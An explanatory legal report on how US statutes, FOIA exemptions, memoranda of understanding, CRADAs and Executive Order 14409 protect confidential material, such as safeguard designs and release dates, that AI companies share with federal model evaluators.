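# How US law protects AI companies' secrets when they share models with federal evaluators

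## What companies hand to federal evaluators and what they risk

In the United States, companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) let government staff test some of them before public release. No federal statute requires this, so participation is voluntary. The companies often supply versions with the safeguards removed and documents explaining how the safeguards work. A competitor or a criminal could exploit either. Whether the government keeps this material secret depends on agreements, exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a criminal statute aimed at federal employees, and lawsuits that a company can bring before or after a disclosure. Congress wrote none of the statutes with AI models in mind.

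### The federal evaluators

A small centre in the Commerce Department does most of the testing, and it has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's executive order on AI, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. NIST announced the institute's first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By November 2026 news reports were calling it CAISSI, and NIST's page for the centre now gives its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and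 Standards for Super Intelligence. The mandate on that page is almost word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The centre is weaker than its mandate might suggest. It has no permanent director and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish translation of an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US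 government test AI models*. A company that shares a secret with the centre therefore has to consider who will run the centre in a year and who that person will answer to.

Other agencies test models too. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025). In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. It directed officials to set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary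 framework for early government access.

Evaluators need non-public access because a released product hides much of what they want to measure. A commercial chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the refusal is evidence about the safeguards, not about how much the model could have helped. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the underlying capability while the company can still make changes. Company documents also let testers go straight to the likely weak points, as Anthropic explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Everyone who vouches for this arrangement takes part in it, but it has produced concrete results. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and used that access to learn the system's architecture. Its staff later found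 two new vulnerabilities in the released version and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### What changes hands

Seven kinds of material come up in discussions of government testing. Companies and NIST have publicly confirmed that American evaluators have received some of them. Others are only possibilities, or are inferred from how the 2026 framework would have to work.

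| Material | Why it is sensitive | Have companies shared it with US evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| Query access to an unreleased model through an interface | The outputs show what the model can do before rivals know | Yes, on the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Versions with safeguards reduced or removed | They answer requests that the released product blocks | Yes, on Anthropic's account |
| Safeguard designs | An attacker learns where to aim, and a rival learns how to build | Yes for Anthropic; OpenAI describes this only for British evaluators |
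| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company | Possible; neither company reports it |
| Training details | They could save a rival months of research | Possible; neither company reports it |
| Release dates | Rivals can time their own launches | Implied by the 2026 framework |
| Customer lists | Rivals learn whom to court | Possible under the 2026 framework |

Developers "frequently provide" evaluators with models that have no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of the centre's May 2026 agreements. Anthropic went further and gave the evaluators details of its safeguard architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and its policies on specific prohibited requests. It also let them see the scores that its classifiers assigned to their attacks. These classifiers are separate AI systems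 that read a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks like misuse.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. A company that offers only interface access keeps the weights on its own servers and can end that access at any time. However, the May 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from a company's ordinary servers, so a test there might require a copy of the weights on government-approved machines. NIST did not address this in its announcement.

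The entries for release dates and customers are inferred from Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that can use the model before general release. A company that uses this window almost unavoidably reveals roughly when it plans to launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials have also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, which would make the date even more sensitive. Because companies and officials are to choose the trusted partners together, a company may well name customers it wants on the list.

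### Trade secrets and other confidential information

Lawyers sort this material into two broad classes, one of which is trade secrets. A trade secret is generally defined as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An undocumented training method that every laboratory already uses has no value as a secret, and a valuable method may lose its protection if the company emails it without restriction. If a company can't show that it gave a document to the government in confidence, it may weaken its trade secret claim against everyone else. Courts use a narrower definition of "trade secret" in FOIA cases.

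Confidential commercial information covers business information, such as a launch plan or a customer list, that the owner keeps private but that falls outside the narrow definition of a trade secret.

Secrecy about safeguards also helps prevent misuse. Anthropic published only a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections around one of its models. The company explained that the internal version contained proprietary information and material that could help people misuse the model. Money can, in principle, make up for a lost commercial advantage, but it does much less to remedy the loss of a safeguard that attackers have learned to evade.

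### Four ways to lose a secret

A company can lose control of its material through a public records request, a leak, use by another part of the government, or theft.

FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, so a company's rival can file as easily as a journalist. If no exemption applies, the agency must release the record, and any secret in it cannot be made secret again. Requests in this area have begun. On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for records about the voluntary framework, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Neither is a technical secret, but the participating companies may have preferred not to be named.

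Leaks come from individuals, such as an evaluator who might pass a document to a reporter, or take a job at a competitor and remember what the document contained. Leaks through job changes are hard to police because the field is small and the government recruits from the companies it tests. For example, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher ran CAISI for four days in 2026. According to NIST, the centre has also offered guest researcher arrangements, so some people who work near sensitive material may not be ordinary federal employees.

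A company may suffer even if its material never becomes public, because another part of the government could use it. NIST has announced that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests. The centre also works with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and according to NIST it has an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during federal procurement. A poor test result could therefore reach a regulator or a buyer. Anthropic had particular reason to consider this risk in the spring of 2026, when it renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware described the two relationships as separate and did not report that any test results passed between them.

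Companies fear theft by an intruder more than any other loss of model weights, and it is the loss the law does least to prevent. Computer intrusion is already a federal crime, but prosecutors can seldom bring a hacker who works for a foreign state to trial, and a conviction does not recover a copied file. Protection therefore depends on network security. Anthropic relies on security measures to protect weights, and in 2025 it designed them against "non-state threat actors", which excludes the best-resourced attackers. A copy held by the government would give intruders one more place to break into.

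The law mainly addresses records requests and leaks, because in both cases a federal official makes a choice that a statute can forbid or punish. Limits on use inside the government depend largely on what the company negotiated into its agreement. Executive Order 14409 addresses all four risks by calling for requirements on confidentiality and nondisclosure, insider risk, use, and cybersecurity. Officials were supposed to spell out those requirements in the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the terms are.

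### A running example

The legal instruments differ most in which material they reach, and one invented case makes the differences easier to follow. A company deals with evaluators at the Commerce Department centre, and the dealings involve four items:

- interface access to an unreleased model without safeguards
- a ten-page description of the company's misuse classifier
- the planned release date of the model
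- a test report, which the evaluators write themselves

The company keeps the weights, which removes the worst theft scenario, but an intruder who stole the evaluators' login could still question a model that answers anything. Access to the model is a service rather than a document, so an agency cannot release it in the ordinary way in response to a records request. Such a request could reach the evaluators' saved prompts and the model's answers, because those sit in government files.

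The classifier description looks like a trade secret in the general sense. The company did research to produce it, rivals would like to have it, and it stays valuable for as long as the company uses the classifier or anything built on it. The release date fits more naturally under confidential commercial information, and a competitor could exploit it only until the launch makes it public. Two months of protection may be enough for the date but nearly useless for the classifier description.

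Government employees write the test report, but it may repeat passages from the classifier description, record what the model can do, and describe step by step an attack that succeeded. Companies take this risk seriously with private testers. OpenAI, for example, supports outside assessors in publishing their work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the officials carried out the executive order. This reduced the immediate risk of publication, but CAISI continued testing, and its unpublished reports are still government records that people can request.

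### The legal instruments

These are the main instruments that a company can look to for protection:

- A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and it may or may not bind them in law.
- A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a statute with its own confidentiality rules.
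- FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person outside the government.
- Other FOIA exemptions cover classified material, certain internal records, and information that a separate law, known as an Exemption 3 statute, itself keeps from disclosure.
- The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authorisation.
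- In a reverse-FOIA suit, the company that submitted information asks a court to stop an agency from releasing it.
- A claim for compensation seeks money from the government after a disclosure has destroyed a secret's value.

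## The memoranda of understanding and the 2026 voluntary framework

The Commerce Department centre negotiates access to models separately with each developer. It started with two memoranda of understanding in 2024, and has since revised them and signed agreements with three more companies. In the summer of 2026, Executive Order 14409 opened a parallel channel led by the security agencies. The confidentiality terms of both arrangements are secret, so outsiders have to judge them from announcements, leaks and general contract law.

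### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an MOU with the US AI Safety Institute. Each MOU set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback.

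In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing those two partnerships as "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST called the three new documents "agreements", so they could be MOUs, CRADAs or something else. The difference matters because Congress wrote confidentiality rules for CRADAs but not for MOUs.

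| What NIST announced | 2024 MOUs | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access before and after public release | Yes | Yes |
| Models with reduced or no safeguards | No mention | Developers "frequently" supply them |
| Testing in classified environments | No mention | Yes |
| Other participants | British institute, for feedback | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Confidentiality terms | No mention | No mention |

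Other agencies' participation probably matters most for secrecy. These agencies work with CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce, which began with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, and has grown since, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A confidentiality promise that covers only NIST staff would leave out most of these people. It would also leave out the White House office to which CAISI officials now informally report, as described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

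Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they completed the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department did not explain the removal. Copies of the announcement remain on press-release sites, and neither outlet reported that the government had cancelled the agreements.

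### What outsiders infer about confidentiality

Without the text, outsiders have to reason from how the companies behave. Anthropic gave evaluators lists of known vulnerabilities and models without safeguards, so it very likely had some written promise of secrecy. Outsiders still can't tell from this whom the promise covers, how long it lasts or what happens if someone breaks it.

CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but it did not name any of the models. It may have promised the companies not to name them, or it may simply have been cautious.

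The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. This does not necessarily mean that the agreements required the government to keep results secret, since an agreement can leave that choice to the government.

### When a memorandum binds the government

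Jackson's (2024) press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 MOUs as "non-legally binding agreements". If that is right, a company whose secrets leaked could not sue the government for breaking the MOU.

A document's title does not determine whether it is a contract. In *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most contract claims against the government, said that any agreement can be a contract if it meets the usual requirements. The requirements are an intent to be bound, consideration, reasonably definite terms, and a government official with authority to make the contract.

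An MOU is an enforceable contract only if both sides intend to take on legal duties. Agencies often state in an MOU that it creates no legal obligations, which usually defeats a contract claim. However, the parties can make some parts of a document binding and others not. Companies discussing a merger, for example, regularly sign a letter of intent in which the confidentiality clause is binding but the deal itself is not. An MOU with NIST could likewise include a binding confidentiality clause.

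**Consideration.** Each side must give or promise something in exchange for what it gets. The company gives access to a valuable model, but what the government gives is less clear. In 2024 NIST announced only that the institute "plans to" provide safety feedback, and a plan that the institute can drop at will is not a promise. A commitment to protect the company's secrets in return for access would be much better consideration.

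To be enforceable, the terms must be definite enough for a court to tell what the government promised and whether it broke the promise. A clause that bars NIST from giving marked documents to anyone outside the agency would probably be definite enough, but one that says NIST will treat sensitive information "appropriately" might not be. NIST promoted the May 2026 agreements as flexible enough to respond to advances in AI. Flexible terms help evaluators who need to change their tests, but they are harder to enforce.

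**Authority.** The official who signs must actually have the power to bind the government. A private company can be bound if its signatory reasonably appeared to have that power, but the federal government cannot. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee acting for a federal insurer had told Idaho farmers that their wheat was insurable, although the insurer's regulations excluded most of it. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority.

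This rule should worry AI companies because, although NIST can make contracts, the head of a small centre inside it may not have the authority to do so. NIST's announcements do not identify who signed the MOUs for the government or under what authority. A company can protect itself by asking for the signatory's written delegation of authority before it hands anything over.

The press claim that the memoranda are non-binding is plausible under these requirements but unproven. Jackson quoted no clause or official to support it, and she seems to have assumed, incorrectly, that a memorandum of understanding is non-binding by definition. She is probably right about access, because participation was voluntary and nothing in the announcement suggests that either company took on a duty to deliver its models. There is no public evidence on whether any confidentiality promises were binding. A company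 may also have signed a separate nondisclosure agreement, which NIST would have had little reason to announce. The value of even a binding promise depends on what a court would award for breaking it.

### What a non-binding promise is worth

A government promise to keep a company's information private can help the company even if no court would enforce it. If someone requests the company's documents under FOIA, the promise is evidence that the information is confidential, which helps the agency withhold it under Exemption 4. It also supports a later trade secret claim against a competitor, as evidence that the company took reasonable steps to keep the secret.

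For either purpose, the company needs a written document, ideally one that predates the handover and describes the kinds of material the company will share. An informal understanding with an official is much weaker, especially at a centre that changes leaders so often, because the official may not be there to confirm it when a records request arrives.

Anthropic and OpenAI shared material under the 2024 terms and later renegotiated them. If the new MOUs replaced the old assurances of confidentiality without preserving them for material already in government files, someone seeking those files could argue that the assurances had lapsed. Lawyers normally prevent this with a survival clause, which keeps confidentiality duties in force after an agreement ends, and a company that renegotiates should insist on one.

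If an MOU reserves NIST's right to publish evaluation results, the company will find it hard to argue that it expected those results to stay private. This concern is realistic because publication was part of the original arrangement. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### Executive Order 14409

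In section 3(b) of the order, which the Federal Register printed in full, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA director and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the offices that they must consult. Under the framework a developer can:

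1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners
3. work with the government to choose those trusted partners

The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". This is the most explicit public commitment to secrecy in any arrangement for testing frontier models, though it is weaker than its wording suggests.

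The order does not define "appropriate", so the officials who design the framework decide how strict the requirements are. The phrase also applies only to access, the second item on the list. A company that asks whether its model is covered will have to describe an unfinished product, and one that helps choose trusted partners may name its customers. The order does not require confidentiality for either conversation. Officials could have added such a requirement to the framework, and a company should check whether they did.

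The order's 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public launch. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as running before the public release, but the government could learn about a model considerably earlier than that description suggests. The order also does not specify what happens to copies, notes and test results after the 30 days. The limit applies to the government's access to the model, so a written description of a classifier could stay in agency files for years.

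A company cannot enforce the order, because under section 5(c) it creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its employees. If an official ignores the nondisclosure requirements, the company cannot sue under section 3(b). Presidents put this clause in almost every executive order, so it is not a sign of bad faith towards AI companies. The clause limits only the order itself, so a contract that a company and an authorised official sign under the framework can still create enforceable rights.

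An executive order also cannot override a statute. Section 5(b) requires officials to carry out the order consistently with applicable law, which includes FOIA. To withhold requested records, an agency must therefore still find a FOIA exemption that covers them, whatever the framework provides on confidentiality.

Companies keep one form of leverage because they can refuse to take part if they dislike the terms. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or pre-approval of new models. It is debatable, though, how free companies are to refuse in practice. In the same month as the order, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, as Forlini reported. Companies that saw this may hesitate to bargain hard over a nondisclosure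 clause.

### What is known of the framework

The order gave officials until August 1, 2026, and a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline. Axios also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An unnamed White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

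On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller firms. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but it does not report that anyone signed a contract.

The White House decided not to publish the framework and to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the lawsuit seeking its release, the government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according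 to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Seven pages is short for a document that has to explain which models are covered, how access works and how the government will protect what it receives, so the detailed terms may be in separate agreements with each company.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who were briefed on the August meetings and spoke to Axios anonymously. On their account:

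- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework contains no clear definition of either, and open models are excluded.
- The government will limit which employees can use a model during the review period.
- The models will sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review.

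The access limits and logs are useful protections. Logs deter leaks, because employees know that investigators can trace a disclosure, and they give the company evidence if something goes wrong. The company should ask for the right to see the logs. Involving several offices increases the risk, since each office adds people who could leak the material or use it for another purpose.

As with classified testing, storing a model in a high-security environment could mean that the government holds a copy of the weights, or only that evaluators connect to the company's servers from a secure room. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming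 (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards).

The definition of a covered model also limits when the framework's secrecy terms apply. A company with a less advanced system, or one that shares a model before the NSA director has decided whether it is covered, may have no protection under the framework. It would have to rely on its own agreement with the Commerce Department centre, if it has one.

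Critics have mostly attacked the framework's secrecy as bad for the public. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also makes companies less likely to join. Firms that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. A lawyer would be unlikely to advise a client to share its most valuable product under a confidentiality clause that neither of them has read.

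Participating companies are better off because they can read the framework's terms and keep a copy. If the framework contains a promise of confidentiality, that promise can serve as evidence of an assurance of privacy, even though the public has never seen the framework.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

The halt to CAISI's publications began while officials were drafting the framework. The Wall Street Journal reported the halt in June 2026, citing unnamed sources who said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction.

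In July, Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story confirms the halt, but not who ordered it or why. The halt has lasted well beyond the framework's August 1 deadline.

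The halt may give companies' secrets some extra protection, but they should not rely on it, because officials imposed it for their own reasons and can lift it at any time. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He relied on the Journal's report and pointed to CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The halt does little for American developers' secrets in cases like this, because CAISI does not need confidential access to evaluate an open model that anyone can download.

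Not all the developers wanted CAISI sidelined. According to the Journal, OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, and the company publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

### The memorandum in the running example

Suppose the company in the running example signs an MOU with the Commerce Department centre. The centre promises in the MOU to keep confidential any information the company marks as proprietary, but both sides also agree that the MOU creates no legal obligations.

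When evaluators access the model through an interface, the company's technical controls matter more than the MOU. The company can give each evaluator a separate login, record every query and cut off access if it sees something suspicious. The MOU mainly helps settle who gets a login. If staff from other agencies will join the tests, the company should have them named in the MOU and ask each agency to accept the same terms.

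The MOU gives the most protection to the ten-page classifier description. The company marks every page before sending it, so the MOU's promise plainly applies. If a competitor later requests the document under FOIA, the company can cite the MOU as an assurance of privacy. But if an evaluator emails the description to a friend at a rival firm, the company has no contract claim. It can complain, stop cooperating and seek a remedy under other laws.

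A company can easily lose protection for a model's release date. Someone at the company will probably mention the date on a call or in a scheduling email without marking it "proprietary", and on a strict reading, the confidentiality promise does not cover unmarked information. The company can fix this by sending a marked written confirmation after the call, or better, by negotiating a clause that also covers oral information.

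The test report is the hardest item to protect because the evaluators write it, which leaves the company nothing to mark. The promise may cover passages copied from the classifier description, but it probably does not cover the evaluators' own findings, including their account of the attack that worked. The company needs a separate clause that lets it review the report before the centre shares it. Without that clause, the company is relying on a publication halt that officials could end at any time.

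If the parties instead made the confidentiality paragraph binding, and an official with written authority signed for the government, the evaluator's email about the classifier could be a breach of contract by the United States. This assumes that the access the company gives to its model counts as consideration for the promise. The release date and the test report would be no safer, because making the promise binding does not expand what it covers.

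## Cooperative research and development agreements

A company that wants firmer protection than an MOU provides can ask for a CRADA. Congress created these agreements in 1986 to move technology from federal laboratories to private industry, and it added confidentiality rules in 1989 because companies were avoiding them. A CRADA is a contract, so it avoids most of the doubts about whether an MOU binds the government.

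### Who can sign and what each side contributes

*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* of the U.S. Code lets a federal agency permit the director of any laboratory it operates to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with almost any outside party, including companies, universities, foundations and state governments. Laboratories that contractors run for the government, such as Los Alamos, can also sign if the agency approves the work beforehand.

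The company and the laboratory both contribute to a specified research or development project that fits the laboratory's mission. Either can supply staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but only the company can pay the other side. In the running example, the company would contribute access to its model and the classifier description, and the centre would contribute its evaluators' time and testing tools.

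A CRADA is neither a purchase nor a grant, mainly because the government cannot pay the company. In a purchase, the government pays for something it will use itself, while in a grant it gives someone money or property to serve a public purpose. The statute expressly excludes procurement contracts, so a company can sign a CRADA without bidding or accepting the standard purchasing clauses, some of which give the government broad rights in technical data.

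These agreements also help with two problems that can make an MOU unenforceable in court. The laboratory has to contribute something, which supplies the consideration, and a statute gives the director the power to sign. The company still needs to check that the agency gave the director permission to do so.

In return, the government gets some rights in inventions. If a company employee invents something under the agreement, the company keeps ownership but normally gives the government a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention for research or other government purposes. If a laboratory employee is an inventor, the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, and the government keeps a free licence. In exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can require the company to license that invention to someone else.

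### The two secrecy rules

Subsection (c)(7) treats information differently depending on its source. Paragraph (A) covers information the government obtains from the company through research or other activities under the technology-transfer chapter. It bars disclosure of any "trade secrets or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential."

This ban has no time limit, and it doesn't require the company to mark anything. It covers more than responses to records requests, so an official who emailed a secret to a reporter would be breaking it. However, paragraph (A) takes its definitions from FOIA's Exemption 4, so the ban doesn't protect information that falls outside that exemption. The section sets no penalty for officials who break the ban and gives the company no express right to sue.

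Paragraph (B) covers information that comes from the project's research and development and that would have counted as a trade secret or as confidential if the company had supplied it. The laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections against the dissemination of such information", including an exemption from FOIA, for up to five years after its development.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the laboratory, so a company that wants its results protected should negotiate a clause that requires the laboratory to use this power.

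Congress added an exception to the five-year limit in 2021. An agency can now authorise up to 30 years of protection in total if it decides that the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization". AI companies will struggle to use this exception because a frontier model may go on sale weeks after the tests, and a report on its weaknesses is not intended for sale.

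The extension may also be legally flawed. A law enacted after October 28, 2009 must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify as a withholding statute, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*. The five-year rule predates this requirement, but the 2021 clause does not, and it lacks the citation. Someone requesting a record in its sixth year could argue that the extension has no effect on FOIA. The agency could reply that Congress was only lengthening an existing FOIA exemption.

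### Whether courts accept the rules under FOIA

The secrecy rules are most useful against a records request if they count as an Exemption 3 statute. A court tested them after DeLorme, a mapping company, asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce Department agency, for digital scans of its nautical charts. NOAA had made 202 of the scans in anticipation of a CRADA with a different company, BSB Electronic Charts, and 21 after signing it.

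In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine let NOAA withhold all the scans for five years after developing them. The judge read the statute broadly, so it covered even scans that NOAA had made before any signed agreement existed. He also quoted a congressional report that called the threat of FOIA disclosure "the biggest reason to date for companies declining to enter CRADAs".

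The ruling only modestly supports the Exemption 3 claim. DeLorme never disputed that the statute qualified, so the judge treated the point as conceded and didn't analyse it. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

The statute's wording is better evidence. The Justice Department's FOIA guide quotes an appeals court's requirement that an Exemption 3 statute "must, on its face, exempt matters from disclosure". Paragraph (A) flatly prohibits disclosure, and paragraph (B) refers to FOIA by its place in the U.S. Code, so both would probably meet that requirement.

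NOAA wanted permanent protection for the 21 later scans, arguing that BSB's staff had worked "side-by-side" with its own to make them. The judge held that the presence of the company's staff did not make the scans information obtained from the company, so they got five years of protection like the rest. A court could reach the same conclusion about a report that government evaluators write after long calls with a company's engineers.

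### NIST's standard terms

The statute leaves many terms for the parties to negotiate. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a template, shows what the agency has been willing to offer, although NIST may have changed its terms since.

Several of the terms help protect a company's secrets. NIST may use proprietary information only for the purposes in the agreed research plan, and it needs the company's written consent before giving the information to anyone else, unless a law requires disclosure. It must tell the company promptly about requests for the information. These duties continue after the agreement ends, and NIST must then return or destroy any material the company supplied, unless they agree otherwise in writing.

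The template also limits NIST's project team to NIST employees. This is a significant restriction for a centre that tests models alongside staff from other agencies, and a company should be reluctant to give it up. The company has less reason to worry about whether NIST's signatories have authority than it would under an MOU, because no contract exists until the chief counsel, the head of the relevant NIST unit and the director of the technology partnerships office have all signed.

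Other terms protect the company less. The company must put a notice on all the proprietary information it delivers, which the statute doesn't require. NIST promises only its "best efforts" to keep the information confidential. NIST also isn't liable for releasing a document if it first consults the company and then concludes that it can't lawfully withhold the document. Nor can the agreement stop employees from exercising their rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

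Under the template's dispute clause, disagreements go to the people who signed the CRADA, and if they can't agree, either side can end it. The template provides no compensation for a leaked secret, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. Spectrum Sciences, a contractor, did so successfully after the Air Force disclosed its information.

The template's biggest gap is that it doesn't commit NIST to the five-year protection for results in paragraph (B). The two sides exchange all data first produced under the agreement, and each can use it for its own purposes, subject to its other duties under the agreement. Before either publishes, the other gets 30 days to check for proprietary information and unprotected patentable ideas. A company can use those 30 days to remove its own secrets from a NIST paper, but it has no clear right to block findings that NIST's staff made themselves.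 It should therefore ask for a five-year clause in the appendix that records changes to the standard terms.

Two further clauses could cause problems for an AI company. One requires each side to report promptly, in writing, any invention it makes under the research plan. AI companies often keep new methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, so an engineer who improves the classifier as part of the project might have to describe the improvement to NIST. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the plan to the tests and leaving out its own engineering. The other clause makes the CRADA replace all earlier understandings on the same subject. If an earlier MOU gave the company a right to review reports, the company would need to copy that right into the CRADA to keep it.

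### The CRADA in the running example

Suppose that the company signs a CRADA with NIST on the template's terms, and that the centre tests the model under it.

The company supplied the classifier description, so paragraph (A) clearly forbids disclosing it for as long as it stays confidential. The company should still put the notice on every page, because the contract protections depend on it.

A model's planned release date is better protected under a CRADA than under the MOU. If someone at the company mentions the date on a call, the contract may not cover it, but the statute protects confidential commercial information even if no one marked it confidential. That protection ends when the company announces the launch.

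Interface access is harder to classify because it produces a mixture of government and company material. The evaluators write the prompts, but the model's answers come from the company's servers, which helps the company argue that the government obtained the answers from the company. A requester could reply that the answers are results of the project because they exist only in response to the evaluators' questions. The parties can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how NIST will treat the logs, although their agreement can't change what the statute means.

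Passages in the test report that the evaluators copied from the classifier description are still information from the company, so paragraph (A) protects them permanently. The evaluators' own findings, including their account of the successful attack, get at most the protection of paragraph (B). The attack would probably count as confidential if it had come from the company, since no company would publish a working method for defeating its safeguards.

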